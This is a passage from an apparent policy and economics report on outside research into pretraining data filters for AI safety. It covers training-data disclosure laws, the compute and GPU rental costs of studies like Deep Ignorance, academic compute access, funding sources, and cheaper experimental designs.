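If four motives can explain every decision to withhold results and three more can explain every decision to publish, nothing a developer does could count against the theory. Testing it would require records of the filtering studies that researchers proposed or completed at each company, and of what happened to those studies in internal review. Former employees might be able to describe some cases, but existing reports contain none that concern filtering.

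### What disclosure rules require

Governments could require companies to disclose filtering details that they will not volunteer. AB 2013 covers models released since 2022 and lists twelve topics that a developer's summary must address. One is whether the developer cleaned, processed or otherwise modified its datasets, and why (FindLaw, 2025). The list does not mention a filter's method, the amount it removed or its effect on the model, so a developer could arguably comply by writing that it filtered its data to improve quality and safety. Developers must state the size of their datasets, but may give general ranges, which are too imprecise to show how much a filter removed.

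The first summaries were as general as the law allowed, and perhaps too general to comply with it. According to Popular AI, OpenAI's summary covers its systems together and divides their data into broad groups, such as public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. These categories don't show how OpenAI filtered the data for any particular model.

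AB2013 does not define "high-level summary." *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) argues that xAI's case becomes much weaker if California accepts summaries like those from OpenAI and Anthropic, because they show that a developer can comply without revealing anything valuable. But such summaries would also give researchers almost nothing they could use to study filtering.

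The law's future is uncertain. A federal appeals court heard xAI's challenge to it on 18 November 2026. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reported that the judges appeared sceptical of the company's arguments. One judge also pressed California's lawyer on the limits of the state's power to demand information. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, and developers still had to comply.

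The outcome may depend on the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to forbid it. Judge Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech, which the state has more freedom to regulate, but he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on this point. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, filed a brief supporting disclosure. It argued that courts should apply a relaxed test to laws that give the public accurate information about products, and that AB 2013 did not appear to unduly burden xAI (Knight Institute, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026).

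A broad ruling for xAI (now SpaceXAI) could also endanger other state AI transparency laws, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. Even if these laws survive, they may not reveal much about filters. SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets from what they publish, as Sokhansanj notes, and a company that considers its filtering method a trade secret could try to use that exception to withhold it.

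Similarly, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models since August 2025 to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The European Commission's template has sections on data sources, respect for copyright and measures to remove illegal content. But most text about pathogens is legal, so a developer could fill in the required sections without mentioning a biology filter.

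Researchers have also tried comparing developers publicly through the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford-led scorecard of how much each developer discloses. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, and training data was one of the areas where companies disclosed least. The first edition, in 2023, gave developers a point for describing any filter they used against harmful content, even if they hadn't measured how the filter affected the model.

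## What it costs to train a model from scratch

Outside researchers who can't get filtering results from the companies have to train matched models themselves. Computation is their largest predictable cost, and they can estimate it from the size of the model, the amount of text, and the speed and price of the processors.

### From parameters and tokens to GPU-hours

Training handles each token in two passes. In the forward pass, the model predicts the token, and each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. In the backward pass, the training program works out how to adjust every parameter to improve the prediction, which takes about twice as many operations. For a model with P parameters and D training tokens, the total number of operations is therefore about

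C = 2PD + 4PD = 6PD

EleutherAI took this formula from a 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues to work out how much computation *Deep Ignorance* had used. EleutherAI's appendix gives the backward pass as 2PD, but this must be a mistake, because the backward pass has to be 4PD for the total to be 6PD.

Each model had 6.86 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, so the formula predicts 2.26 × 10²² operations. The real runs used more:

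8.32 × (6.86 × 10⁹) × (5.50 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.14 × 10²²

The factor is 8.32 instead of 6 mainly because EleutherAI's program repeated some calculations to save memory. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, and storing all of them takes a lot of a processor's memory, so the program discarded some and recalculated them when needed. Repeating the whole forward pass would raise the factor from 6 to 8.

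The number of GPU-hours a training run needs is its total operations divided by the number one GPU completes in an hour. Nvidia gives the H100 a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, which is usual in training. In EleutherAI's runs, each H100 averaged 558 trillion, or 56 percent of the peak, a share called the utilisation. Utilisation never reaches 100 percent because GPUs spend part of their time fetching data from memory and exchanging results with each other. EleutherAI also cites an engineering handbook's figure of 794.5 trillion for the highest speed achievable in practice, and its runs reached 70 percent of that.

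The 56 percent figure includes the recomputed steps. If we count only the 6PD operations that training strictly requires, each processor averaged about 402 trillion operations per second, or 41 percent of the peak. A reader comparing the utilisation of two training runs needs to know which method each team used.

With EleutherAI's figures, one complete run takes

3.14 × 10²² / (558 × 10¹² × 3,600) ≈ 15,632 GPU-hours

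or about five days on the team's cluster of 128 H100s. The average speed varied by only about 0.3 percent from run to run, so a team that measures its speed in a short trial can predict the length of a full run quite accurately. Utilisation matters as much as price. If badly configured software had halved the speed, each run would have cost twice as much.

### The price of one run

An H100-hour has no single price. S&P Global Energy, which announced daily price assessments for GPU rental in late 2026, says rates differ by processor generation, provider, type of service and contract. It lists separate prices for on-demand service and for interruptible service, in which the customer may lose the processor partway through a job.

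The most recent figure, from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), is an implied H100 rental price of $2.95 an hour on 28 November. At that price, one *Deep Ignorance* run would cost about $46,000.

Other measures of the H100's rental price give different figures. In mid-October, an index of transactions at neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI processors) stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Nebius, one of the larger neoclouds, raised its on-demand price from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. In January, the H100 rented for just under $2, according to Silicon Data figures cited in *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), an article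 on the Russian technology site iXBT.

| Price of an H100-hour in 2026 | Rate | Cost of one run |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon Data, January | just under $2.00 | about $31,000 |
| Neocloud transactions, mid-October | $2.74 | $43,000 |
| Implied price, 28 November | $2.95 | $46,000 |
| Median advertised rate, mid-October | $3.53 | $55,000 |
| Nebius list price from 1 October | $4.50 | $70,000 |

A research team might have to pay more than the lower rates because it needs 128 processors in one place, joined by a fast network, for five uninterrupted days. Interruptible service is a poor fit because losing one processor can stop all the others until the team restarts from a checkpoint. Clusters have also been hard to find at times. During a shortage in the spring of 2026, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* compared renting one to "trying to buy drugs".

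### What the $476,000 contract paid for

EleutherAI did all of its pretraining for *Deep Ignorance* under a computing contract worth $476,000, about ten times the current price of one run. The released models account for part of the difference. They required four pretraining runs of 500 billion tokens: one without a filter and three with filters of different strictness. They also required eight annealing runs of 50 billion tokens, including two for the models trained on false documents. The models with circuit breaking needed no further pretraining. If both of the false-document runs were full length, the total comes to

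4 × 500 + 8 × 50 = 2,400 billion tokens

This is equivalent to about 4.4 complete runs, or 68,000 GPU-hours. Dividing the value of the contract by these hours gives

$476,000 / 68,000 ≈ $7 per GPU-hour

which is more than twice the rental price in late November 2026. EleutherAI did not publish the hourly rate or a breakdown of the spending. The contract also dates from 2025 or earlier, so the team may have paid a different price. But a high rate is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since even Nebius's list price would bring the published runs to only about $307,000.

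The team probably used, or at least paid for, many more hours than the published runs needed. Those runs would have taken 128 processors about 22 days. At $2.95 per processor per hour, $476,000 would rent the same cluster for more than 50 days. Some of the extra time may have gone on trials of the training settings and the annealing data, since the team had to get its baseline above 50 percent on WMDP-Bio. Some runs may have failed, and the cluster may have stood idle while the team studied results and prepared the next run. The paper contains direct evidence only of hardware problems. In the acknowledgements, the team thanks the computing company Prime Intellect for its help "whenever we encountered cluster hardware issues".

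Studying an intervention therefore costs more than the price of a single run. The smallest valid experiment has a baseline and one filtered model, which would take about 31,000 GPU-hours and cost $92,000 at the late-November price. Training each model with three random seeds, to measure how much results vary by chance, would cost about $277,000. Each additional filter that needs its own pretraining run adds about $42,000 before annealing. These figures don't allow for failures, and if EleutherAI's experience is typical, a team should expect to spend at least twice the price of its final runs.

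EleutherAI kept the cost down by annealing several models from the same pretrained checkpoint. An annealing run took about 1,400 GPU-hours, or $4,200 at the late-November price. Training each of the eight models from scratch would have taken 125,000 GPU-hours in total instead of 68,000.

### Larger models

The cost of training depends on the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, so a model with ten times as many parameters, trained on ten times as much text, costs a hundred times as much.

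Many recent large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these models P in the formula is the number used per token. Reflection AI's Beam uses 23 billion of its 501 billion parameters per token and has 23.8 trillion training tokens. By the formula, training it would take 145 times as much compute as training a *Deep Ignorance* model, or about 2.3 million H100-hours at the same efficiency. If Beam used all its parameters for every token, training would take about 22 times as long.

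The table compares these models with others at November 2026 prices. It covers only processor rental for the training described. The figure for Beam comes from the calculation above, so it is less certain than the figures developers reported.

| Training | Processor time | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|
| One *Deep Ignorance* model | 15,632 H100-hours | $46,000 |
| One *Alignment Pretraining* model | about 20,000 H100-hours | $59,000 |
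| All published *Deep Ignorance* runs | 68,000 H100-hours | $201,000 |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b | 2.1 million H100-hours | $6.2 million |
| Reflection AI's Beam | about 2.3 million H100-hours | $6.7 million |
| Arcee AI's Trinity Large | 1.6 million B300-hours | $11.7 million |
| xAI's Grok 4 | about 250 million H100-hours | $730 million |

In late 2025, Arcee AI, a start-up with about 30 employees, trained the open-weight model Trinity Large for 33 days on 2,048 of Nvidia's newer B300 processors, with a budget of roughly $20 million, as Mint reported. The run used about 1.6 million GPU-hours. The B300 rented for about $4.55 an hour at the time, so the run itself would have cost about $7.4 million at market rates.

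Arcee's budget was nearly three times the rental cost of its main run. The budget may also have covered data, staff or smaller trial models, but nobody has published a breakdown of it either. Still, the gap is similar to that for *Deep Ignorance*, where the contract was worth 2.4 times the rental cost of the published runs at late-November prices.

The same gap applies to claims about cheap Chinese models. In *Public Intelligence*, Recht writes that DeepSeek and Moonshot AI "arguably" trained models for less than $10 million, though he concedes that nobody has precise estimates. The figures for gpt-oss and Beam make that plausible for a final run, but the whole project, including failed runs and preliminary experiments, could cost several times more. Recht thinks a consortium of technology companies could easily pay for open models of this kind, and he points out that venture investors are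 giving dozens of new AI companies ten times that $10 million.

Frontier models cost far more. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, around 16,000 times as many as one *Deep Ignorance* run. At EleutherAI's speed and the late-November price, this would cost about $730 million. Epoch's estimate is rough and covers all of Grok 4's training, not just pretraining. A developer with its own data centre would also have costs that differ from the market rent. Grok 4 came out in 2025, so newer frontier models may have used more operations.

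At this scale, even a wealthy company has a reason not to train a baseline. It would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a second model it never intended to sell, just to measure a filter's effect. A company that wants a controlled result will probably use a smaller research model, as Anthropic did.

### Costs that GPU-hours leave out

The $476,000 contract covered only pretraining. EleutherAI developed its filters on processors donated by the cloud company CoreWeave, and the tampering experiments ran on Isambard, a publicly funded British supercomputer. The full filtering run, at about 2,900 GPU-hours, would cost another $8,500 at the late-November price.

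Testing the finished models was also fairly cheap. The team describes four fine-tuning attacks per model, each taking 17 hours on two H200 GPUs, and marks 11 models as tested. If it ran every attack on all 11, the attacks took about 1,500 GPU-hours. That would cost roughly $10,000 at the late-November H200 price of $6.88 per GPU-hour reported by EconoTimes. Running the same fine-tuning on harmless text would have cost about another $10,000.

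Storage is a smaller cost, although it grows with the number of checkpoints a team keeps. EleutherAI released about 490 pretraining and annealing checkpoints. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up nearly 14 gigabytes per checkpoint, or almost 7 terabytes in total. A checkpoint from which training can resume exactly is several times larger, because it also includes the internal state of the training program.

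Data can cost as much as computation. EleutherAI got its web text and the WMDP material for free, but WMDP had cost its makers at least $200,000, about as much as renting processors for all of EleutherAI's published runs at the late-November price. A team studying a subject without such a collection would have to pay experts to make one.

Salaries add to the cost. *Deep Ignorance* has ten authors from three institutions, and its cost in staff time is not public. For example, two engineers at $150,000 a year each would add $300,000 to a year-long project, more than the rental cost of the published runs. At the same rate, Arcee's staff of about 30 would cost $4.5 million a year, and Silicon Valley salaries are often much higher. Engineers also affect the computing bill, because they determine how much of each processor's speed the team can use and how quickly it notices a failing run.

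### How prices and efficiency moved in 2026

Computing hardware usually gets cheaper as it ages, but in 2026 rental prices for older AI processors rose. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reported that by the autumn, prices since January had risen by 35 percent for the H100, 120 percent for the B200 and 160 percent for the H200, citing figures that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz based on data from the firm Ornn. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than at the start of the year. Andreessen Horowitz found that these prices were between 9 and 143 percent higher than they would have been if each processor had lost value steadily over a six-year life.

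The increase reduces how much compute a fixed grant can buy. At January's price of just under $2 per H100-hour, a $476,000 budget would have bought about 240,000 hours. At the late-November price, it would buy 161,000, about a third fewer.

*AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that token prices, which customers pay for a model's input and output, fell over the same period while GPU rents rose. Cheaper tokens reduce the cost of some parts of an intervention study, such as having a language model label documents for a filter or write synthetic documents, but they don't reduce the cost of training.

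Switching to newer processors was not an obvious way to avoid the higher rents. In January, the B200 cost about 2.5 times as much per hour as the H100. By late November it cost $9.52 an hour, or 3.2 times as much. Its peak speed at 16-bit precision is about 2.3 times the H100's, according to Nvidia's specifications, so a team that ran both at the same fraction of peak speed would have paid more for each 16-bit operation on the B200. The B200 can also calculate at lower precision, which is faster, and it has more memory, so a team might need to recompute fewer steps. Whether these advantages outweigh the higher price depends on the model and the engineers' skill.

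Towards the end of the year, the United States tightened its rules on Chinese companies' access to advanced processors, and Asian data centres that had expected Chinese customers began offering their spare capacity to American ones. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* cites an index from the start-up Liquid Compute in which the B300's price fell from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 in November, compared with $4.55 a year earlier. But EconoTimes put the same processor at $10.85 on 28 November, about 50 percent more than the Liquid Compute figure. Changes within one index are therefore more reliable than comparisons between indexes.

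On 30 November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply. A few days later, *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失*, in the Chinese-language US newspaper World Journal, gave a more mixed picture based on other outlets' reporting. Prices for multi-year leases had dropped sharply, and some AI companies that had rented too many processors were reselling the surplus. Hourly rents had stayed fairly stable, although the indices that track them cover mostly neoclouds and miss much of the largest cloud companies' business.

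For a study that needs a cluster for a few weeks, the hourly price matters more than the price of a long lease. Brokers quoted by World Journal also expected AI companies to start renting out their clusters between training runs. If they do, a research team that can start at short notice might get a lower price, but lower prices had not yet shown up in the indices.

The gap in computing power between affordable models and frontier models probably widened in 2026. The cost of renting computing power rose for everyone, but the largest companies had far more new money to spend on it. AI start-ups raised $255.5 billion in the first quarter, and nearly two-thirds of it went to OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Mint. By comparison, Arcee had raised $50 million in total.

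The outlook is better for what a given sum can achieve. Using only some of the parameters for each token lets a small company train a much larger model than it could otherwise afford, and better public data helps too. But frontier developers can use the same methods, and Trinity Large still trails OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on many leading benchmarks. Cheaper ways of reaching a given level of ability would let researchers test interventions on more knowledgeable models than those in *Deep Ignorance*.

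## Why few academic groups train from scratch

The smallest version of the *Deep Ignorance* experiment, with one baseline and one filtered model, takes about 31,000 GPU-hours on H100s. A typical academic researcher can use about four GPUs for a few days at a time. Even if all four were H100s, a week of continuous use would provide only 672 GPU-hours.

### What academics have

For *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues at Brown University surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024. They recruited respondents by word of mouth, on Twitter and through academic Slack channels. About 60 percent of respondents were PhD students. The team asked what computing resources one person could use for one project, not what a whole department owned.

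Most respondents had between one and eight GPUs. Better-equipped respondents could use four for weeks, or eight to sixteen for days. The usual GPUs were Nvidia's RTX 3090 (a desktop card that cost $1,300 at the time), A6000 (a workstation card, $4,800) and A100 (a data-centre processor, $19,000). Only 10 percent of respondents had access to H100s.

Some 85 percent of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. Universities have a good reason to buy hardware instead, since a machine with eight A100s cost less than $200,000 to own, while reserving one from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000. But a university that owns only eight processors can't do a large run that requires 128 for five days.

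The sample was small, and researchers who were frustrated with their equipment may have been more likely to answer. But a larger survey found much the same. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) surveyed 229 first authors of papers on foundation models, which are large models that people adapt to many uses. Most of their projects used one to eight processors, and that had changed little since 2022. The accepted papers that the team collected from eight conferences used a median of four processors but a mean of 46, so a few projects must have used a great many.

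Computing resources differ widely between institutions, which averages don't show. One of Khandelwal's respondents, at an American liberal arts college, had four RTX 3090s in a desktop computer and no cluster. *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025) reports an average of 355 GPUs, mostly A100s, for every 1,000 active users. At that ratio, a team using 128 GPUs would take up the share of 360 users. In Germany, 63 of 102 academic institutions run their own cluster, according to *An Empirical Analysis of High-Performance Computing Education in Germany* (2026).

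One large survey seems to contradict this. In *Resource Democratization*, Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues surveyed more than 500 AI researchers in the United States and found that they worried more about talent and data than about computing power. Academics and industry researchers differed little. In an interview with AIhub, the team suggested that academics had already moved into subfields that need less computing, so they no longer felt the lack of it.

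If that is right, the survey shows how people feel about the work they chose but doesn't measure how many experiments they gave up on. Khandelwal's team asked about those experiments more directly. Two-thirds of their respondents rated their access to processors at 3 out of 5 or lower, a rating that meant they wanted to run some experiments but couldn't. A researcher with four processors learns to avoid topics like pretraining interventions.

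### What a small machine can do

Khandelwal and colleagues think academics give up on training from scratch too early. They estimated how long it would take to train several existing models on ordinary university hardware. For each combination of model and machine, they found the largest batch that fitted in memory, timed a few training steps, and multiplied by the number of steps in the original run. They tried nearly 3,000 configurations and used about 2,000 GPU-hours.

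"$100K or 100 Days: Trade-offs when Pre-Training with Academic Resources" uses Pythia-1B as its main example. EleutherAI trained that model on 64 GPUs in three days, or 192 GPU-days. Four A100s would need 41 days to train the same model with default settings, and 18 days, or 72 GPU-days, with the best settings the researchers found.

Part of the saving came from faster software and part from better use of memory. During training, a processor has to hold the weights, the corrections it is calculating for them, and running averages of past corrections. With common settings this takes about 16 bytes per parameter, so a model with 6.9 billion parameters needs

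6.9 × 10⁹ × 16 ≈ 110 gigabytes

and an A100 has 80. A team can split this material across several processors, move some of it to the computer's ordinary memory, or recalculate intermediate results, as EleutherAI did. Each method costs time. But the freed memory lets the processor handle more text at once, which sometimes more than makes up for the delay.

The paper's title refers to a choice between money and time. A $130,000 machine with four H100s could train Pythia-1B in 8 days, while a $4,000 machine with two RTX 3090s would take 108 days. The run is cheap for a group that already owns the H100s, since 8 days of use accounts for about $600 of the machine's price if it lasts five years.

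These results are encouraging for models of about a billion parameters but not for larger ones. The table gives the team's estimates for two Pythia models. The last column extends them to *Deep Ignorance*, which used the same architecture as Pythia-6.9B but trained its models on 550 billion tokens instead of 300 billion.

| Hardware | Pythia-1B | Pythia-6.9B | One *Deep Ignorance* model |
|---|---|---|---|
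| 8 RTX 3090s | 30 days | 1,250 days | about 6 years |
| 4 A100s | 18 days | 170 days | about 10 months |
| 8 A100s | 9 days | 77 days | about 140 days |
| 8 H100s | 4 days | 32 days | about 59 days |

A researcher with four A100s would need about 20 months to train a matched pair of *Deep Ignorance* models. A matched pair of Pythia-1B models would take 36 days, and three seeds of each model would take 108 days.

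Even the shorter times assume that nothing goes wrong, because the team timed only a few steps on randomly generated data and did not train any of the models to completion. Their figure for eight H100s, extended to 550 billion tokens, comes to about 11,300 GPU-hours, 28 percent less than the 15,632 that EleutherAI calculated from its real runs. Some difference is expected, since EleutherAI spread its work over 128 processors and recalculated many intermediate results.

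The models are also old, and developers now train small models on far more text. Khandelwal's team notes that Ai2's first OLMo-1B was trained on ten times as many tokens as Pythia-1B. With that many tokens, the 18-day run would take about six months. The benchmark therefore shows that many university groups could run a controlled experiment on a small model with a modest amount of text, but not that they could repeat *Deep Ignorance*.

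### Obstacles other than money

University clusters serve many people, and their rules suit short jobs. One of Khandelwal's respondents reported waiting two or three days for processors, and another said waits were much longer before conference deadlines. A run that exceeds the time limit has to save its state, stop and queue again. 41 percent of respondents also said their cluster could not run one job across several machines. On such a cluster, a model may be limited to the eight processors in one machine, even if the university owns a hundred.

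Getting access to a cluster can require a separate application. *An Empirical Analysis of High-Performance Computing Education in Germany* identifies 87 academic clusters. Ten are open only to particular research groups, twelve require outside users to submit a proposal for peer review, and only nine grant access on a simple request.

Raising money for computation also takes time that most academics don't have. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that the share of applications funded by the US National Science Foundation fell from 26 to 19 percent in the 2025 financial year. At that rate, an average applicant would have to write about five proposals for each grant. Universities get no reimbursement for work on the unsuccessful ones, and some programmes expect the university to commit money, facilities or staff before they make an award.

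The sums are also large by university standards. Allen and Taufer analysed 146 research-intensive universities and found that, in states that qualify for a federal programme to build research capacity, the median university spent $6.1 million on computing research in the 2024 financial year. EleutherAI's $476,000 contract would have used 8 percent of that. Few of Khandelwal's respondents had any money for cloud computing, which suggests that grants cover salaries more readily than rented processors, but neither survey asked about this directly.

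Time is another constraint. The median project in the survey by Hao and colleagues lasted 123 days. Training a matched pair of *Deep Ignorance* models on eight H100s would take about 117 days, leaving less than a week to build the filter, test the models and write the paper. If a fault ruined the second run near its end, the project would overrun by two months.

Published papers often understate the computing power behind the research. Hao's team compared the processor use reported in 140 papers with the first authors' survey answers. In 46 percent of cases, the authors had used more than the paper stated. Some said they had used the rest for experiments they left out of the paper. A student who plans a project from published figures will therefore tend to underestimate the computing power it needs.

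The professional reward for this effort is uncertain. In Hao's data, the number of processors a paper used was only modestly related to how often it was cited, although total computing power had a stronger link. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026), a study of papers from leading language-processing conferences, reached the conclusion in its title. A student who can publish several papers using a few processors has little reason to risk spending a year on one pretraining run.

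Engineering skill is also scarce, and the lack of it makes training more expensive. In Khandelwal's benchmark, the best combination of memory-saving methods trained the Pythia models 2.3 times as fast as the median combination and 4.7 times as fast as the worst, so a group that picked its settings arbitrarily would typically need more than twice the time. The team found the best settings by testing all of them, which took a few hours for each model and machine, and released the program that runs the tests. No such program exists for finding a faulty network link in a cluster of 128 processors, or for deciding whether a sudden rise in the training error is harmless. People learn to do these things by running large jobs, most of which are in industry.

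People who do learn these skills are in demand at AI companies. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review by an international panel of experts, lists the concentration of skilled people, along with computing power, as a cause of the gap in AI research. Moving to industry doesn't guarantee access to processors, however. Bryan Catanzaro, who leads the team behind Nvidia's Nemotron models, told Fortune (2026) that "we're all supply constrained" and that Nvidia's chief executive sometimes turns down his requests because the company has already sold the chips.

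Finally, researchers can always do cheaper work instead, such as downloading an open-weight model and fine-tuning it within a day. Between 70 and 80 percent of Khandelwal's respondents used their processors for work such as fine-tuning, running finished models and training small ones, while 17 percent pretrained models, all with fewer than a billion parameters. Researchers can often answer useful questions by fine-tuning, but they can't use it to find out what a model would have been like if it had never been trained on a certain kind of text.

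Khandelwal's team cites CLIP, a model that connects images with text, as an example of what a field loses when it skips controlled pretraining. When OpenAI released CLIP in 2021, researchers credited its success largely to a new training objective. Controlled experiments showed three years later that they had given the objective too much credit. By then, many groups had built on the wrong explanation.

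### How many outside studies there are

O'Brien has described *Deep Ignorance* as one of a handful of papers from outside the frontier companies to train language models from scratch. EleutherAI made a similar claim in its article on the study and attributed the scarcity of such papers to cost and effort.

Clearly more than a handful of papers on pretraining language models come from outside frontier labs, so the claim is too strong if taken literally. Hao and colleagues classed 13.3 percent of the foundation-model papers they analysed as about pretraining, or about 800 papers in three years. The true number of outside papers on pretraining language models is smaller, because some of the 800 came from companies, some concerned images, and a language model sorted them from titles and abstracts.

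The claim is much better supported for safety interventions on models of several billion parameters. The table lists five studies discussed in this report, in order of the computation each model needed. For the first three, the processor time is an estimate based on parameter and token counts and EleutherAI's training speed. Small models usually run less efficiently, so the real figures were probably higher.

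| Study | Main institutions | Parameters | Training tokens | H100-hours per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak and colleagues (2023) | University of Sussex, New York University | 124 million | 3.3 billion | about 2 |
| Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) | University of Tübingen | 1 billion | 210 billion | about 900 |
| Sam and colleagues (2026) | Carnegie Mellon University | 1.7 billion | 600 billion | about 4,200 |
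| *Deep Ignorance* (2025) | EleutherAI, UK AI Security Institute, University of Oxford | 6.9 billion | 550 billion | 15,632 |
| *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) | Geodesic Research | 6.9 billion | more than 500 billion | about 20,000 |

This section does not list every study. *Safety Pretraining* and *Beyond Safe Data* produced models of 1.7 billion parameters, and *DETER* produced models of up to 1 billion. Longpre and colleagues trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters, but several of them worked at Google, so their study doesn't really count as work from outside the frontier labs.

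The largest models trained by university groups in this list had 1.7 billion parameters, about the limit one would expect from the benchmark. Training a model like those of Sam's team would take around three weeks on eight H100s. Of the two studies with larger models, one came from a non-profit group working with a government institute and the other from a small independent laboratory.

Those two studies are also closely connected, because O'Brien worked on both and Tice and colleagues built on EleutherAI's baseline. Without him or that baseline, there might have been only one such study, or none.

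### Who pays for the larger studies

*Deep Ignorance* drew on several sources of support. Besides the donated processors and the public supercomputer mentioned earlier, it relied on staff from the UK AI Security Institute. A fellowship from ERA, an AI safety programme in Cambridge, partly supported O'Brien, according to EleutherAI's acknowledgements. The acknowledgements do not list who paid for the $476,000 contract, by far the largest item. A group without EleutherAI's contacts would find it hard to get the same support.

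National supercomputers could easily supply the processors. A Swiss respondent to Khandelwal's survey mentioned a plan to give the country's universities access to H100s, and the survey team confirmed that there would be about 10,000, all in the national supercomputer, Alps. A group with all of Alps to itself could train a matched pair of *Deep Ignorance* models in about three hours. Access therefore depends on how the operators divide the machine's time, and on whether they will give one group a large block of it for an experiment that deliberately produces a less knowledgeable model.

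The United States divides its public computing time among many users. Allen and Taufer report that the pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers access to processors, data and models, supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. An older NSF programme, ACCESS, offers small allocations quickly and large ones after competitive review. ACCESS has served more than 2,000 institutions, but from 2014 to 2023 researchers at the most research-intensive universities used about three-quarters of the computing time on the national machines.

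Spreading computing time across many groups suits most research, because most projects need only a few processors, but it works badly for pretraining. Ten groups with 3,000 GPU-hours each could not train even one *Deep Ignorance* model unless they pooled their time.

One NAIRR project has tried to do without a large cluster. CHTC's *Breaking the GPU Bottleneck* (2026) describes how researchers in Wisconsin split large AI training tasks into small pieces and sent them to machines at different sites. This could suit a study with many small models, since each can train separately. A single large model is harder to divide because its processors have to exchange results at every step, and a slow link delays them all.

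Some public money goes to a specialised institute instead of to individual groups. In August 2025, the NSF and Nvidia announced $152 million for Ai2 to build open models for scientific research ($75 million from the NSF and $77 million from Nvidia). That is about 320 times the value of EleutherAI's contract. The models must be open, so other researchers benefit too. For example, Ai2 invites them to test a different recipe by branching from the checkpoints of its new Olmicro models. But Ai2 decides which models to train, and a university group that wants to filter the corpus differently from the start of training still has to pay for its own run.

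State-funded laboratories such as IFM in Abu Dhabi and the Swiss consortium mentioned earlier could also afford to train a matched pair of models the size of those in *Deep Ignorance*, since they have already trained far larger ones. But their main aim is to build capable models, and a filtered copy of a small model would do little for that.

The outlook changed in 2026, partly for the worse. In September, the NSF awarded $35 million for a centre to run NAIRR permanently, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center. The centre is still deciding how the service will work, so it could still reserve some large blocks of time for pretraining experiments. The current award for ACCESS ends in 2027. When EleutherAI encouraged outside researchers to take up pretraining in 2025, it cited falling GPU prices and better software. The software is still available, but GPU rental prices rose sharply in 2026.

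Public programmes are also unlikely to bring academics level with companies. The *International AI Safety Report* concluded that efforts to widen access to computing would help many people but would probably do little to close the gap in AI research. Academics may not need to close that gap to study pretraining interventions. The experiments in the table took between two and 20,000 GPU-hours per model, and the largest figure is less than a hundredth of what OpenAI used for gpt-oss-120b.

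### Whether donors shape the questions

Researchers who depend on donated computing time may end up studying what the donors care about. Hao and colleagues found that among about 1,000 papers that named the type of funder, governments supported 85.5 percent, companies 29.3 percent and foundations 10.3 percent. Some papers named more than one type. Only about 15 percent of all the papers in the study gave any funding details, so the true share with corporate support could be higher or lower.

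Companies that donate processors have commercial interests. Fortune reports that Nvidia builds its Nemotron models to strengthen a community of developers who rely on its hardware and software, and the same motive could explain its support for Ai2. Nvidia has an interest in more people training models, but no obvious stake in whether filtering works. But a company that sells processors might be less keen to fund research into whether small, cheap experiments can replace large ones.

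Government money comes with priorities too. Allen and Taufer worry that academics who need grants for promotion will pursue "what is fundable" instead of what they think matters most. They cite the US Department of Energy's $293 million call for AI research in science, which opened in March 2026 with a first deadline about six weeks later. Such a short deadline may favour groups that already have partners and administrative staff. They raise this as a concern for others to investigate and do not claim to have measured the effect.

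*Deep Ignorance* offers some evidence against the cruder version of the worry, that sponsors commission studies to get flattering results. The paper's list of contributions credits the idea to Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, so the government institute did not simply commission the study. The team also published results that made filtering look worse, including that it did not stop the model from using information supplied in the prompt.

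Influence over the choice of topic is harder to rule out. The two largest studies in the table deal with biological weapons and with AI that acts against its developers' intentions, both central concerns for funders of AI safety. A researcher studying how a toxicity filter affects how well a model handles minority dialects might struggle to get 30,000 GPU-hours. Checking this would require seeing the applications that donors and supercomputing centres turned down, which they rarely publish.

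## Cheaper experiments, and whether their results hold for large models

Researchers who can't afford to train a pair of 7-billion-parameter models can still study pretraining interventions in four cheaper ways. Each replaces part of the full experiment with an assumption.

| Design | What it saves | What researchers have to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Train a series of small models and fit a trend | Most of the computation, because both the models and their corpora are smaller | The trend continues at larger sizes |
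| Branch from a released checkpoint | All the training before that point | A late change has about the same effect as one made from the start |
| Start the intervention at different times | Any early training that the models have in common | The start time explains the results, and not the amount of altered text |
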